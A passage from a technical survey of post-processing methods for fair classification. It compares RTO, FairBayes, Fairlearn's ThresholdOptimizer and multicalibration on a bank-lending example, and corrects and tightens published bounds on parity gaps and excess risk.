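Exact equalised odds is the hardest case because both error rates must match, so every group must operate at the same point. That point must lie inside all the hulls, so a group whose scores predict well may lose some accuracy. In a second example from the guide, which compares patients by race, the rule ignores an Asian patient's score with probability 0.445 and, when it does, predicts a return to hospital with probability 0.511. Fairlearn warns that this makes predictions worse for one group without improving them for another, which philosophers call levelling down.

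### Linear programs over error rates

With some slack, the groups need not share one point. Cruz and Hardt give each group its own pair of error rates, limit each pair to the group's hull and allow the pairs to differ by at most $r$ in either rate. The total loss from mistakes is a weighted sum of these rates, and a hull computed from a sample is a polygon, so the problem is a linear program. Standard solvers handle such programs quickly, and the method works for any number of groups.

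The earlier example of the bank with 100 applicants in each group shows how much the slack can help. The bank's classifier made 39 mistakes and failed equalised odds. If the bank has only the yes-or-no decisions, the best rule with exact equalised odds randomly rejects 22% of those the classifier accepted in group A and randomly accepts 6% of those it rejected in group B. This raises the expected number of mistakes to 50.9. With a slack of 0.1, the bank only has to reject an eighth of those accepted in group A, and the expected number falls to 44.

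When the bank has scores, slack can remove the need for random decisions. Cruz and Hardt show this in an example with a slack of 0.05, where every group's best point is on the edge of its hull. Their software package, error-parity, also covers statistical parity and equality of a single error rate, each with a tolerance, according to the *Constraints* page of its documentation (socialfoundations).

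Jiang and Dobriban (2025), in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, impose several criteria at once. They also choose a pair of error rates for each group. For statistical parity, they require every group's acceptance rate to lie within half the slack of a common value, which they call a centroid. RTO places the same band around $\rho$, but here the solver also optimises the common value.

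Some criteria compare ratios across groups. Predictive parity, for example, requires the same share of accepted applicants to repay in every group. Such criteria become linear only when the ratio's common value is fixed, so Jiang and Dobriban try a grid of values and solve a linear program for each.

The solution gives target error rates, but the bank still needs a rule that produces them. Jiang and Dobriban start with a mixture of two cut-offs per group. If the target lies inside the hull, they add random decisions that ignore the score, choosing the combination expected to change the fewest predictions. They tested the method on up to five groups and four simultaneous criteria. RTO has no counterpart to this, since it fits one constraint on each group's acceptance rate.

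### Where the answers differ

With accurate scores, two groups, no ties and exact parity, all these approaches converge to the same cut-offs as the sample grows and any randomisation width shrinks, although RTO does so only if the bank sets $\rho$ to the best common rate. The table shows how the methods handle statistical parity when these conditions don't all hold.

| Method | Common rate | Slack | Ties at the cut-off | Groups | Labels needed |
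|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTO | Set by the user | Yes | Random, across an interval | Any number | Only to tune $\rho$ and $\gamma$ |
| Sorting, with a search for $\rho$ | Balance condition | Yes | Random, by counting | Any number | No |
| FairBayes | Balance condition | Yes | Deterministic | Two | No |
| `ThresholdOptimizer` | Best measured accuracy | Since version 0.13.0 | Mixture of two cut-offs | Any number | Yes |
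| Jiang and Dobriban | Linear program | Yes | Mixture of cut-offs | Any number | Yes |

The last column covers only labels used for the adjustment, since every method needs labels to train the original model. Whether the adjustment uses labels also determines what happens when the scores are wrong. Suppose that, in the uniform example, the model's scores for group A are only half as far from even odds as they should be. FairBayes still equalises the acceptance rates, but it moves each cut-off by the wrong amount, giving a common rate of 0.318 and an error of 29.0%, compared with 28.75% for the best rule. Methods that choose the common rate by measured accuracy can still find the best rule's rate of 0.375, because the order of the scores within each group has not changed.

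On the sample used for fitting, sorting is also more exact than stochastic gradient descent. In the earlier calculation, averaging the adjustments over 10,000 updates left an expected gap of 7.4 points. Sorting the same 10,000 scores leaves no gap, except that one applicant per group may need a random decision.

Alabdulmohsin and Lucic argue that stochastic methods suit deep learning because they scale to massive datasets. That is a strong argument for training a network, but post-processing needs only one score and one group label per person. Ten million scores take 40 megabytes in 32-bit form, and an ordinary laptop can sort them in about a second. After that, changing $\rho$ or the slack takes almost no time. Running the original network on ten million cases usually takes far longer than either step.

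Gradient descent has a clearer advantage when applicants arrive one at a time and the bank does not want to store their scores. RTO stores only two multipliers per group, and with a constant step size it adapts when the scores drift. If group A's scores suddenly rise, too many of its members pass, and each acceptance raises the adjustment. At the step size of 0.0014 from the earlier example, the adjustment would cover about 63% of the distance to its new level after 1,400 applicants from group A. With a larger step, the adjustment would react faster, but the acceptance rate would fluctuate more. A bank that can store recent scores could get a similar effect by recomputing the quantile over, say, the last 5,000 applicants from each group.

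## What the guarantees say, with numbers

RTO and a sort both equalise acceptance rates among the people used for fitting, but a bank needs the rates to match among future applicants. Alabdulmohsin and Lucic prove one theorem about the gap between acceptance rates in the whole population and another about the error of the fitted rule. The sample size printed in the first theorem needs correcting, and the second theorem's bound is too loose to predict accuracy. Simpler arguments give much stronger bounds on both the gap and the error.

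### The parity bound

Suppose the bank fits RTO with slack $\varepsilon$ on a fresh sample of $N$ people and runs it until it converges. Theorem 1 states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the gap between the highest and lowest acceptance rates in the population is at most

$$\varepsilon + 8\sqrt{\frac{2\log(eN/2)}{N}} + 2\sqrt{\frac{\log(2K/\delta)}{N}},$$

where $K$ is the number of groups and the logarithms are natural. The first square root allows for the bank having chosen its adjustments by looking at the sample. The second allows for an unlucky sample, and it grows slowly with the number of groups and the confidence required. The width $\gamma$ and the quality of the scores do not appear, so a useless score gets the same parity guarantee as a good one.

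For two groups and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound on the gap between the groups' rates exceeds $\varepsilon$ by 0.39 at $N = 10{,}000$ and by 0.047 at $N = 1{,}000{,}000$. Below about 1,200 people, the excess is greater than 1. Two rates can't differ by more than 1, so the bound then places no restriction on the gap.

The proof first considers each group separately. After convergence, the group's acceptance rate in the sample is within $\varepsilon/2$ of the target $\rho$. Alabdulmohsin and Lucic then use Rademacher complexity to bound the difference between sample rate and true rate for all rules of RTO's shape at once. Rademacher complexity measures how well the best rule in a class can match random plus and minus signs attached to the sample. The complexity of sharp cut-offs is known, and the proof shows that RTO's sloping rules are no more complex. A union bound extends the result to all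 $K$ groups together, and the error doubles because one group's rate can be above the target while another's is below it.

The appendix wrongly claims that a sharp cut-off at one end of the randomisation interval always matches the signs at least as well as the best sloping rule. Sometimes only a cut-off inside the interval does. The conclusion still holds, because RTO's rule is an average of the sharp cut-offs between $\theta$ and $\theta + \gamma$, so it cannot match the signs better than the best of those cut-offs.

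### Which sample size counts

The proof uses the sample from a single group, but the theorem gives $N$ as the size of the whole sample. Suppose a bank's sample has a million people, of whom only 100 belong to group B, and the bank uses a target rate of 0.375 and a width close to zero. The true acceptance rate in group B then varies around the target with a standard deviation of about 0.048. The gap between the true rate and the target exceeds 0.047 about a third of the time, whereas the printed bound allows this at most 5% of the time.

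$N$ should therefore be the size of the smallest group. With 10,000 people split equally between two groups, the part beyond $\varepsilon$ is 0.53 instead of 0.39. With a 90–10 split, it is above 1.

A bank that samples people without regard to group can plan for this. *FedFACT* (2025), which post-processes classifiers trained across several organisations that keep their data separate, includes a suitable formula. To get more than $M$ members of a group with population share $p$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, it is enough to sample

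$$\frac{2M}{p} + \frac{1}{2p^2}\log\frac{1}{\delta}$$

people. For 1,000 members of a group that makes up a tenth of the population, this comes to about 20,150. The formula is cautious, since about 10,500 would do.

### A sharper bound on the gap

The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality is a standard result about how closely a sample follows its population. For $n$ independent scores, the share above a cut-off in the sample differs from the true share by more than $s$, at any cut-off whatever, with probability at most $2e^{-2ns^2}$. Because it covers all cut-offs at once, the bank can choose its cut-off after seeing the sample. With $n_k$ people in group $k$, every group's true rate is within

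$$s_k = \sqrt{\frac{\log(2K/\delta)}{2n_k}}$$

of its sample rate, with probability at least $1-\delta$. The population gap is then at most $\varepsilon$ plus the two largest values of $s_k$. With 1,000 people in each of two groups and $\delta = 0.05$, the addition is 0.094. The same bound applies to RTO, since its rule is an average of cut-offs. With equal groups, the whole addition is smaller than the second square root in Theorem 1 alone.

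When scores have no ties and the cut-off is sharp, the bank can do better. If it accepts the top share $\rho$ of $n$ sampled people, the true acceptance rate at that cut-off follows a beta distribution with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{\rho(1-\rho)/n}$, whatever the distribution of the scores. The last column of the table uses this result with exact parity and $\rho = 0.375$.

| People in each of two groups | Theorem 1, with $N$ as group size | DKW | Direct calculation |
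|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.09 | 0.094 | 0.042 |
| 10,000 | 0.39 | 0.030 | 0.013 |
| 100,000 | 0.14 | 0.009 | 0.004 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.047 | 0.003 | 0.001 |

A loose bound can add unnecessary error. Suppose the bank has 1,000 people per group and must keep the true gap below 0.1 with 95% confidence. If it relies on DKW, it has to fit with a slack of about 0.006, whereas the direct calculation allows about 0.06. In the uniform example, where $\eta$ runs from 0 to 1 in group A and from 0 to 0.6 in group B, the smaller slack adds about 0.6 percentage points of error for no real benefit.

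An audit adds more noise. If the bank correctly fits a rule for exact parity and the regulator checks it on another 1,000 people per group, the measured gap will be within about 6 points of zero 95% of the time.

All these figures hold only if the fitting sample is independent of the data used to train the scores and the population has not changed since. Sakata and Fukuchi describe FairBayes as training the scores and searching for the cut-offs on the same sample. The DKW argument doesn't cover that, but it applies if the search uses people who were not in the training sample.

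In *FaiREE*, Li, Zou and Zhang (2022) also aim for guarantees that hold at a given sample size and for any distribution. They argue that most earlier guarantees rely on assumptions about the distribution and often need large samples, so a modest sample can lead to violations. Their algorithm covers equal opportunity and equalised odds as well as statistical parity.

### The excess-risk bound

Theorem 2 compares the error of RTO's rule with that of the optimal constrained rule $h^*$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the excess risk is at most

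$$2\gamma + \frac{8(2 + 1/\gamma)}{N^{1/3}} + E\,|2\eta(x) - 1 - f(x)| + 4\sqrt{\frac{2K + 2\log(2/\delta)}{N}}.$$

The first term comes from making random decisions. The second comes from fitting on a sample, and it grows as the interval narrows. The third is the average error of the scores, which more fitting data cannot reduce. The last depends on the number of groups and the confidence level.

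If the scores are perfect, the third term is zero and the best width is $2N^{-1/6}$, which is 0.2 at a million people. The remaining terms are then 0.40, 0.56 and 0.013, which total 0.97. In the uniform example, a bank that rejects everybody has an excess risk of only 0.1125. The theorem cannot show that RTO beats this policy until the sample reaches about $1.5 \times 10^{11}$ people. A bound of 0.1 requires about $3 \times 10^{11}$ people, more than thirty times the number alive. Halving the bound takes roughly 64 times as much data.

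The looseness comes from the proof, which goes as follows.

1. The loss for one person is $-f(x)h(x)$. Since $h$ rises with slope $1/\gamma$, people in the same group with similar scores have similar losses.
2. The proof cuts the range of scores into $N^{1/3}$ pieces and treats everyone within a piece alike. Comparing how often each piece occurs in the sample and in the population gives a bound of order $1/(\gamma N^{1/3})$ on the difference between sample loss and population loss.
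3. The fitted rule minimises the sample loss plus the quadratic term, which is never more than $\gamma/2$. The proof allows $\gamma$ for it, once in the sample and once in the population.
4. Replacing $f$ with $2\eta - 1$ adds the score-error term.

In step 2, the appendix gives the number of pieces as $N^{1/3} + K$. Each group has its own adjustment, so the correct number is $K N^{1/3}$. The printed bound still holds for two groups after this correction, but with many groups part of its second term should grow with $\sqrt{K}$.

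A more serious problem with the comparison rule is that the 2021 theorem defines $h^*$ as the most accurate rule that is fair *on the training sample*. In the uniform example, such a rule could reject everyone in the sample and apply the single cut-off of 1/2 to everyone else. It satisfies parity on the sample, and its population error is 0.2667, the same as with no constraint. No rule that meets parity in the population can have an error below 0.2875, so RTO cannot approach 0.2667 while meeting population parity. The proof instead uses a rule that is fair in the population, as in Alabdulmohsin's 2020 wording of the theorem. The proof still skips a step, because such a rule will usually miss parity slightly on the sample. Filling this gap adds a term about the same size as the DKW error.

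The theorem also guarantees only that a suitable target rate $\rho$ exists. The 2020 version claims that the method converges to the optimal rule even when it fixes $\rho$ in advance. That claim is false in general, because no amount of data removes the error that a poorly chosen rate adds.

Once corrected, Theorem 2 establishes consistency. If the scores converge to $2\eta - 1$, the bank uses the right $\rho$, and the width shrinks slowly enough that $\gamma N^{1/3} \to \infty$, the error converges to that of the optimal constrained rule. A width proportional to $N^{-1/6}$ shrinks slowly enough. The main text of the 2020 paper misprints the width condition as $\gamma N^{-1/3} \to \infty$, which is impossible for a shrinking width, but the appendix states it correctly.

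### A shorter route to a better bound

For exact parity at the best target rate, a few lines give a useful bound on the excess risk. Compare the fitted rule with the rule RTO would produce if it could see the whole population. In each group, the two rules have the same shape and differ only in the adjustment, so one of them gives every applicant at least as high a chance of acceptance as the other. The average difference between these chances is therefore just the difference between the two acceptance rates, which by DKW is at most $s_k$. Changing one person's decision costs at most 1 in expected accuracy, because the score is never outside the range from −1 to 1. The random decisions add at most $\gamma/8$, as an earlier section showed. With $n$ as the size of the smallest group, the excess risk is at most

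$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(2K/\delta)}{2n}} + \frac{\gamma}{8} + E\,|2\eta(x) - 1 - f(x)|.$$

With perfect scores, 1,000 people in each of two groups and $\gamma = 0.1$, this comes to 0.059. With half a million in each group and $\gamma = 0.01$, it is 0.0033, about 300 times smaller than the best that Theorem 2 can give for the same million people. The term $1/\gamma$ no longer appears, so the bank can shrink the width as fast as it likes. The original proof requires $\gamma N^{1/3} \to \infty$, but the method does not.

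Even this bound is pessimistic. In the uniform example, with 1,000 people per group and a sharp cut-off, the average excess risk is about 0.0002. Errors in the two cut-offs mostly trade accuracy against parity. If A's acceptance rate is 2 points above B's by chance, the overall error falls by about 0.25 points, and it rises by as much if B's rate is 2 points higher instead. These effects cancel on average, leaving only a much smaller second-order loss.

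### The best possible rates

A rule can gain accuracy by violating parity, so its ordinary excess risk can be negative. In the uniform example, the single cut-off has an excess risk of −0.0208 relative to the best parity rule. *Minimax Optimal Fair Classification with Bounded Demographic Disparity* corrects for this with a fairness-aware excess risk, which adds the multiplier times the amount by which the gap exceeds the slack. For the single cut-off this adds $0.125 \times 1/3 = 0.0417$, so the total is +0.0208.

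The paper then asks how small any method can make this quantity when it has to learn $\eta$ and the cut-offs from the same $n$ labelled people. A minimax lower bound is an error that no method can beat on every distribution in a given class. When parity requires group cut-offs and the gap changes continuously as they move, the bound is a constant times

$$n^{-(\kappa+1)\beta/(2\beta+d)} + n^{-(\kappa+1)/(2\kappa)}.$$

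Here $d$ is the number of features and $\beta$ measures how smoothly $\eta$ varies with them. The share of people within a distance $s$ of the cut-offs grows roughly as $s^\kappa$. The first term comes from learning $\eta$, and the second from locating the cut-offs.

In the uniform example $\kappa = 1$, so the second term is $1/n$, which agrees with the tiny second-order loss calculated above. With ten features and $\beta = 1$, the first term is $n^{-1/6}$, which is far larger. Locating the cut-offs is the harder task only when $\kappa > 1 + d/(2\beta)$, which is 6 with these values. A bank that wants a more accurate fair rule will therefore usually gain more by improving its scores than its cut-offs. The exponent $-1/6$ also appears in Theorem 2, but there it applies even when the bank knows $\eta$ perfectly.

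The earlier plug-in methods, including the first FairBayes and the Fair Plug-in Rule by Zeng and colleagues, had no finite-sample analysis. Their successor, FairBayes-DDP+, attains the minimax rate, and its fairness gap approaches the permitted level as the sample grows. Over 1,000 repetitions on the Adult income data, its gap averaged 0.096 when the permitted gap was 0.10, and 0.008 when exact parity was required.

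These results cover the two-group case. They assume that $\eta$ is smooth and that the features have a density bounded away from zero wherever people occur, which rules out most purely categorical data. The constant in the lower bound is unspecified, so a bank cannot use the rate to calculate a bound for its own sample.

### Guarantees for more general methods

Xian and Zhao (2024), in *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification*, study a broader problem that includes several classes and unknown group membership. Their method, LinearPost, solves a linear program on unlabelled people. The program chooses the common acceptance rate as well, and its multipliers sum to zero across groups, as in the balance condition. If $p$ is the smallest group's share of the population, and ignoring logarithms and the number of classes, the gap on new people exceeds the slack by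 at most a constant times

$$\frac{1}{p\sqrt{N}}.$$

The guarantee applies to the population, not just the fitting sample, and depends explicitly on the size of the small group. For known groups, DKW gives $1/\sqrt{pN}$. For a group making up 1% of a million people, that is 0.01 before constants, compared with 0.1 for LinearPost.

The bound on LinearPost's excess risk contains $1/(\varepsilon p\sqrt{N})$, which becomes infinite at exact parity. Xian and Zhao attribute this to the need to estimate the constraint from a sample, and warn that a very small slack can cause overfitting, so that fairness gained on the sample does not carry over to the population. However, when the groups and the right target rate are known, the shorter argument above gives a finite bound at exact parity. The theorem for LinearPost also assumes that one class is strictly best for almost everyone, which the method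 ensures by adding a little random noise to the scores.

The recent method closest to RTO is in *Randomized multi-class classification under system constraints* (Chzhen, Hebiri and Taturyan, 2025). It also smooths a constrained problem and solves the dual by stochastic optimisation, but it smooths with entropy instead of a quadratic term. Its guarantees cover both the error and the constraints for the algorithm's final output, whereas RTO's parity theorem applies only after convergence, which a bank that stops after a fixed number of updates may not have reached. The paper makes few assumptions about the distribution, and its bounds separate the error in the estimated losses and constraints from the error due to post-processing. But it requires that some rule satisfy every constraint strictly. No rule can do this when exact parity is written as two opposite inequalities, so the slack has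 to be positive.

Work on regression, where the model predicts a number, relies on similar facts. In *Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints*, the bound on the fairness violation depends only on the unlabelled sample and holds for any base model, as Theorem 1 does for RTO. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) bounds unfairness by the distance between each group's sample and population distribution functions, which DKW controls. Its criterion requires equal distributions at every value of another variable, so the method divides that variable into intervals and fits each one separately. More intervals make the comparison finer, but some intervals may then contain nobody from a small group.

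Theory is further along for regression than for classification. *Meta Optimality for Demographic Parity Constrained Regression via Post-Processing* (2025) shows that post-processing an ordinary regression model can achieve the minimax rate under demographic parity in a range of settings, so practitioners can focus on improving that model. For classification, Sakata and Fukuchi wrote in June 2026 that a complete account of the trade-off between accuracy and statistical parity was still an open problem, with results only for special cases.

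## When a fixed model's scores are good enough

The excess-risk bound for RTO includes the average distance between the score $f$ and $2\eta - 1$, so it guarantees the optimal constrained rule only if the scores approach the true probabilities. Xian and Zhao prove a similar bound for LinearPost, in which errors in the model's estimates add at most their average to the risk. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. For statistical parity, a score can be far from $2\eta - 1$ and still give the optimal rule, as long as it ranks the people that rule would accept above the rest of their group.

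### Order and calibration

If the bank requires exact parity, uses a narrow randomisation width and tunes $\rho$ on labelled data, RTO depends only on the order of the scores within each group, as sorting does. A score that ranks each group's members in the same order as $\eta$ therefore leads to the optimal constrained rule, given enough labels to find the best rate. Some ranking mistakes are also harmless, such as placing an applicant with $\eta = 0.8$ above one with $\eta = 0.9$ when the bank accepts both.

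The covariance version by Alabdulmohsin sets both groups' cut-offs with one multiplier, so it works only if a given score means the same thing in both groups. Correct order within each group is not enough. In the uniform example, $\eta$ runs from 0 to 1 in group A and from 0 to 0.6 in group B. If the model is right about A but reports half the true probability for everyone in B, the order within B is still correct, but the same score means different things in the two groups. The table shows the results for this model when the width is close to zero.

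| Method | Cut-off on $\eta$ in A | Cut-off on $\eta$ in B | Common rate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTO, with $\rho$ tuned on labels | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 28.75% |
| Covariance version | 0.769 | 0.462 | 0.231 | 30.4% |

The covariance version makes the cut-offs on the *reported* probabilities average 1/2, at 0.769 and 0.231. The second corresponds to a true probability of 0.462. Both methods achieve parity, but the covariance version accepts too few people and adds 1.7 percentage points of error. The average score error is 0.15, so the theorem's bound on the loss from this source alone is 15 percentage points.

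FairBayes and any other method that puts estimated probabilities into the single-multiplier formula need calibrated scores for the same reason. The formula also appears in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (2026).

A positive width makes RTO slightly sensitive to calibration as well. Halving B's probabilities moves its scores closer together, so an interval of width 0.1 contains 16.7% of the group instead of 8.3%. The extra random decisions raise the overall error by about 0.05 points.

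Alabdulmohsin considers calibrated scores a reasonable assumption because standard methods can produce them. He cites Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to the scores, and temperature scaling, which divides a network's raw outputs by a constant. Both usually apply one formula to the whole population. One formula cannot correct the scores in this example, because raising a score for B also raises the same score for A. The bank would have to calibrate each group separately, which needs labelled data from each.

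Some criteria require the scores to have the right values as well as the right order. In *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, Benger and Ligett (2026) study one of these, sufficiency, which requires accepted applicants to repay at the same rate in every group, and likewise for rejected applicants. The values matter because their method calculates these repayment rates from the scores. They prove that calibration within each group is enough to find the best rule that uses only the score and the group.

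That rule may still be much worse than one that uses all the applicant's features, because a calibrated score can ignore most of them.

### A score that ignores a useful feature

In *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (2017), Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues constructed cases in which post-processing does no better than chance although a good fair rule exists. Later papers disagree about what these cases assume. Alabdulmohsin and Lucic say the cases do not contradict RTO's guarantee, because the post-processing step receives only yes-or-no predictions, not scores. Cruz and Hardt describe them as examples for specific loss functions and predictors, and the 2017 paper supports their description.

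All the cases use populations from one family. In one such population, half of all applicants repay. Group membership, coded 1 or 0, matches the label for 90% of people. A second feature, such as whether the applicant has repaid an earlier loan, matches the label for 80%. Among people with the same label, group membership and the second feature are independent.

| Group | Repaid an earlier loan | Share of population | $\eta$ |
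|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 0.37 | 0.973 |
| 1 | No | 0.13 | 0.692 |
| 0 | Yes | 0.13 | 0.308 |
| 0 | No | 0.37 | 0.027 |

A model trained only to minimise error accepts everyone in group 1 and nobody in group 0, with an error of 10%. It ignores the earlier loan, which never moves $\eta$ across 1/2. If the bank then imposes equalised odds on these decisions, it can only accept the same random share of each group, so the error is 50%. Accepting exactly those who repaid an earlier loan would satisfy equalised odds with an error of 20%. Alabdulmohsin and Lucic describe this case correctly, since the post-processing step receives only yes-or-no decisions.

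But Woodworth and colleagues give a second example with real-valued scores. The model is linear, minimises squared error, and has a limit on the total size of its weights, a common precaution against overfitting. In this population the limit is 0.3. The best model spends all of it on group membership, because that feature is slightly more predictive, and gives everyone in group 1 a score of 0.65 and everyone in group 0 a score of 0.35. Post-processing again has nothing to work with inside either group, and the best it can do is predict 0.5 for everyone, with a squared error of 0.25. Putting the whole weight on the earlier loan would satisfy equalised odds with a squared error of 0.1825. (The formula in the paper gives 0.2425 because of a sign slip, but the conclusion holds either way.)

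These examples all concern equalised odds, but the same problem arises under statistical parity. If RTO receives the scores 0.65 and 0.35, converted to 0.3 and −0.3 on its own scale, it has to accept people at random within each group, and its error is 50% at every target rate. A rule that uses the earlier loan can accept the 26% of group 0 who repaid one and 26% of group 1, chosen from those who also repaid one. Its error is 42.7%, the lowest possible under parity.

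RTO's theorem still holds here, but only because its score-error term is 0.5, which allows a loss of 50 points. Calibrating the scores to 0.9 and 0.1 would not help either, because everyone in a group would still have the same score.

The difficulty disappears when the scores are the true probabilities from the table. A cut-off between 0.692 and 0.973 in group 1 and one between 0.027 and 0.308 in group 0 then accept exactly the people who repaid an earlier loan. Woodworth and colleagues agree that post-processing is optimal when the model minimises squared error, or any other strictly convex loss, with no restriction on its form. Cruz and Hardt suspect that methods such as gradient boosting come close to this unrestricted minimum on tabular data, which would explain why the counterexamples did not appear in their experiments.

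Woodworth and colleagues recommend applying the fairness constraint twice. The bank trains the model with an approximate constraint on half of the data, then post-processes it on the other half. This uses the data almost as efficiently as possible, but they prove that the training step is computationally intractable in general. They therefore propose a weaker criterion based only on correlations. Under that criterion, correcting the best linear model after training works as well as imposing the constraint during training.

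### Multicalibration

Ordinary calibration doesn't reveal the problem in this example because it concerns only averages over everyone with the same score. Multicalibration also requires the averages to be right within many overlapping subgroups. If people have an estimate of 0.9, about 90% of them should repay, both overall and among those who repaid an earlier loan, those under 30 and every other subgroup on a chosen list. The calibrated scores fail this test. Among those who repaid an earlier loan, 97.3% repay in group 1, where the score is 0.9, and 30.8% repay in group 0, where it is 0.1. Standard algorithms find such discrepancies and correct the estimates until none remains for any subgroup on the list.

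The list can also include the people whom a rival decision rule would accept. This is what makes multicalibration useful for post-processing, and for statistical parity the argument is short. Let $p(x)$ be the estimated probability, $h$ the best parity rule if $p$ were correct, and $c$ any rival rule that satisfies parity. Then

$$E[h(2\eta-1)] = E[h(2p-1)] \ge E[c(2p-1)] = E[c(2\eta-1)].$$

The first equality holds if $p$ is calibrated within each group, since $h$ depends only on $p$ and the group. The inequality holds because $h$ is the best parity rule according to $p$. The last equality requires only that $p$ be right on average over the people $c$ accepts. So $h$ is at least as accurate as $c$, even if $p$ is wrong about most individuals.

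Hu, Livni-Navon and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of this result in *Omnipredictors for Constrained Optimization*. They call the condition on rival rules multiaccuracy and require it within each group. If the estimates are also calibrated in each group, post-processing nearly matches the best fair rule in a chosen class and nearly satisfies the constraints. The result covers statistical parity, equal opportunity and equalised odds. The same estimates work for all three, so the bank can train the model before it knows which criterion will apply. To find the rule, the bank solves the constrained problem as if each label were drawn with probability $p(x)$, which requires only unlabelled data. Other theorems in the paper cover more general losses and constraints under stronger conditions.

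Hu and colleagues assume that each person belongs to exactly one group. *Multicalibrated Regression for Downstream Fairness* (Globus-Harris, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) independently proves a result for overlapping groups, such as women and Black applicants. Its main theorem concerns equal false positive rates. The optimal rule still has one multiplier per group, so ten overlapping groups need ten multipliers, whereas a separate cut-off for every combination of groups could require 1,024 cut-offs. The estimates must pass extra checks on sets of people defined by the possible cut-offs.

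If the multicalibration error is at most $\alpha$, the error of their rule exceeds that of the best fair rule in the class by at most

$$5\alpha + 4\sqrt{\alpha}.$$

For $\alpha = 0.0001$ this is 4 percentage points, and the theorem requires about 250 billion rounds of the algorithm. In practice, Globus-Harris and colleagues ran their algorithm for 2,000 rounds on ordinary gradient-boosted trees, without multicalibrating them, and still kept the fairness violation within the limit they had set.

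Both results guarantee less than the optimal constrained rule, because they compare the fitted rule only with the best fair rule in a particular class. If that class contains only simple rules, even the best may be poor. Multicalibration also requires labels and the applicants' features. A bank that sees only a rented model's score and each applicant's group can check calibration by group but cannot look for the kind of failure that Woodworth and colleagues describe.

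### Missing features

Multicalibration cannot recover information that is missing from the data. Suppose that, in the uniform example, the model's scores for group A are perfect, but the bank's data contain nothing useful about members of group B, so the model gives each of them the group's average, 0.3. The best parity rule that uses these scores accepts the top 30% of A and a random 30% of B. Its error is 35.5%, compared with 28.75% when the scores are perfect for both groups.

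Group B bears most of this loss. Under the optimal constrained rule, 61% of its creditworthy members would get a loan, and about 49% of the group's loans would be repaid. Instead, only 30% of its creditworthy members get a loan, and only 30% of the group's loans are repaid. The acceptance rates are equal, so a parity audit would not detect the problem. Hardt and colleagues warned about this carelessness in one group, but here it results from missing data, not bad faith. The bank needs better information about group B, and more fitting data or a different post-processing method would not help.

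### Biased labels

Wrong labels do little harm to a parity rule if the errors are spread evenly within a group. Suppose the records wrongly show a random fifth of B's repayers as defaulters. A model that knows the applicant's group learns $0.8\eta$ instead of $\eta$ for B, which leaves the order of B's applicants unchanged. RTO therefore still accepts the right people at any given target rate. But if the bank also used these labels to choose the common rate, it would pick 0.324 instead of 0.375, which raises the true error from 28.75% to 29.0%.

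Without a parity constraint, the effect on B is much worse. Its highest estimate is now 0.48, so a single cut-off of 1/2 rejects the entire group. With correct labels, the same cut-off would have accepted 31% of B's creditworthy members. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) reports experiments that flipped 20%, 80% or all of the positive labels in a disadvantaged group before training. The flips greatly changed that group's true positive rate and damaged equal opportunity considerably more than underrepresenting the group did.

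Errors that depend on other features can also change the order. Suppose half of group B lives in a district where people repay as often as the rest of B, but the records miss half of their repayments. At a common acceptance rate of 0.375, the bank would accept 17% of B's members in that district and 58% of those elsewhere. The overall error rises by 1.3 points. Parity between A and B still holds, and the scores look perfectly calibrated when the bank checks them against its own records.

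Alabdulmohsin and Lucic tested RTO on credit-card default data after deliberately biasing the training set. They dropped half of the training records in which the code for sex differed from the label, and left the test data unchanged. Post-processing raised test accuracy for all four classifiers, by 0.6 to 1.1 points. The type of bias helps explain this gain. Dropping those records doubles the odds of a positive label for one sex and halves them for the other, so a true probability of 0.5 becomes 0.667 or 0.333. If the model uses sex as a feature, the order within each sex stays the same, so separate cut-offs can undo the damage exactly. Equalising acceptance rates gives roughly those cut-offs when the sexes have similar true probabilities. The experiment is therefore a favourable case for post-processing, and it provides little evidence about bias that varies within a group.

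Such bias needs treatment before or during training. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) models how the biased data arose from the unbiased values and trains the classifier to predict the unbiased label. This requires an assumption about the source of the bias that the data alone may not confirm. Fairness constraints during training might also help, and a bank that only adjusts a fixed model would miss their benefits. Cruz and Hardt cite one study in which these constraints improved accuracy under label noise by improving what the model learned about small subpopulations, and another that links the constraints to better performance when the population changes.

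### A population that changes

The guarantees assume that future applicants resemble those in the fitting sample. *Classification with Fairness Constraints* (2018) bounds the extra error from a mismatch using the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. If the bank designs its rule for an estimated distribution, the rule's error is at most that of the best fair rule plus twice the distance between the estimated and true distributions. A distance of 0.05 could therefore add up to 10 percentage points to the error.

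The calculation for parity is simpler. If a group's score distribution moves by a distance $d$, its acceptance rate changes by at most $d$. Suppose the bank has fitted the optimal cut-offs in the uniform example, and then a recession reduces the range of $\eta$ in group B from 0–0.6 to 0–0.5. If the scores reflect the change, B's acceptance rate falls from 37.5% to 25%. The distribution has moved by 0.167, so the rate could have fallen by up to 16.7 points. The bank can see this as soon as the new applications arrive, and can refit the cut-offs without waiting for labels. Globus-Harris and colleagues also cite a result by Kim and colleagues that multicalibrated predictors can adapt to a new mix of applicants about as well as models retrained with reweighted data.

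A recession is harder to detect if the applicants' features stay the same and only their chances of repaying fall, because the scores don't change and the acceptance rates remain equal. If everyone in B becomes one sixth less likely to repay, their ranking is unchanged and the best common acceptance rate drops from 0.375 to 0.333. Keeping the old rate adds only 0.13 points of avoidable error. The avoidable error can be much larger if the recession reduces repayment in some occupations but not others, because the old scores then rank people wrongly. The bank would learn this only much later, from repayment records.

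## Other fairness criteria, more classes and unknown groups

Statistical parity counts every acceptance in a group equally. Other criteria give some acceptances more weight, which changes the cut-offs. The proof of Theorem 1 by Alabdulmohsin shows that, for any constraint of the form $E[w(x)h(x)] = 0$, the best rule accepts when $2\eta(x) - 1 > \mu\,w(x)$, so handling another criterion only requires changing the weight $w(x)$.

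### Equal opportunity

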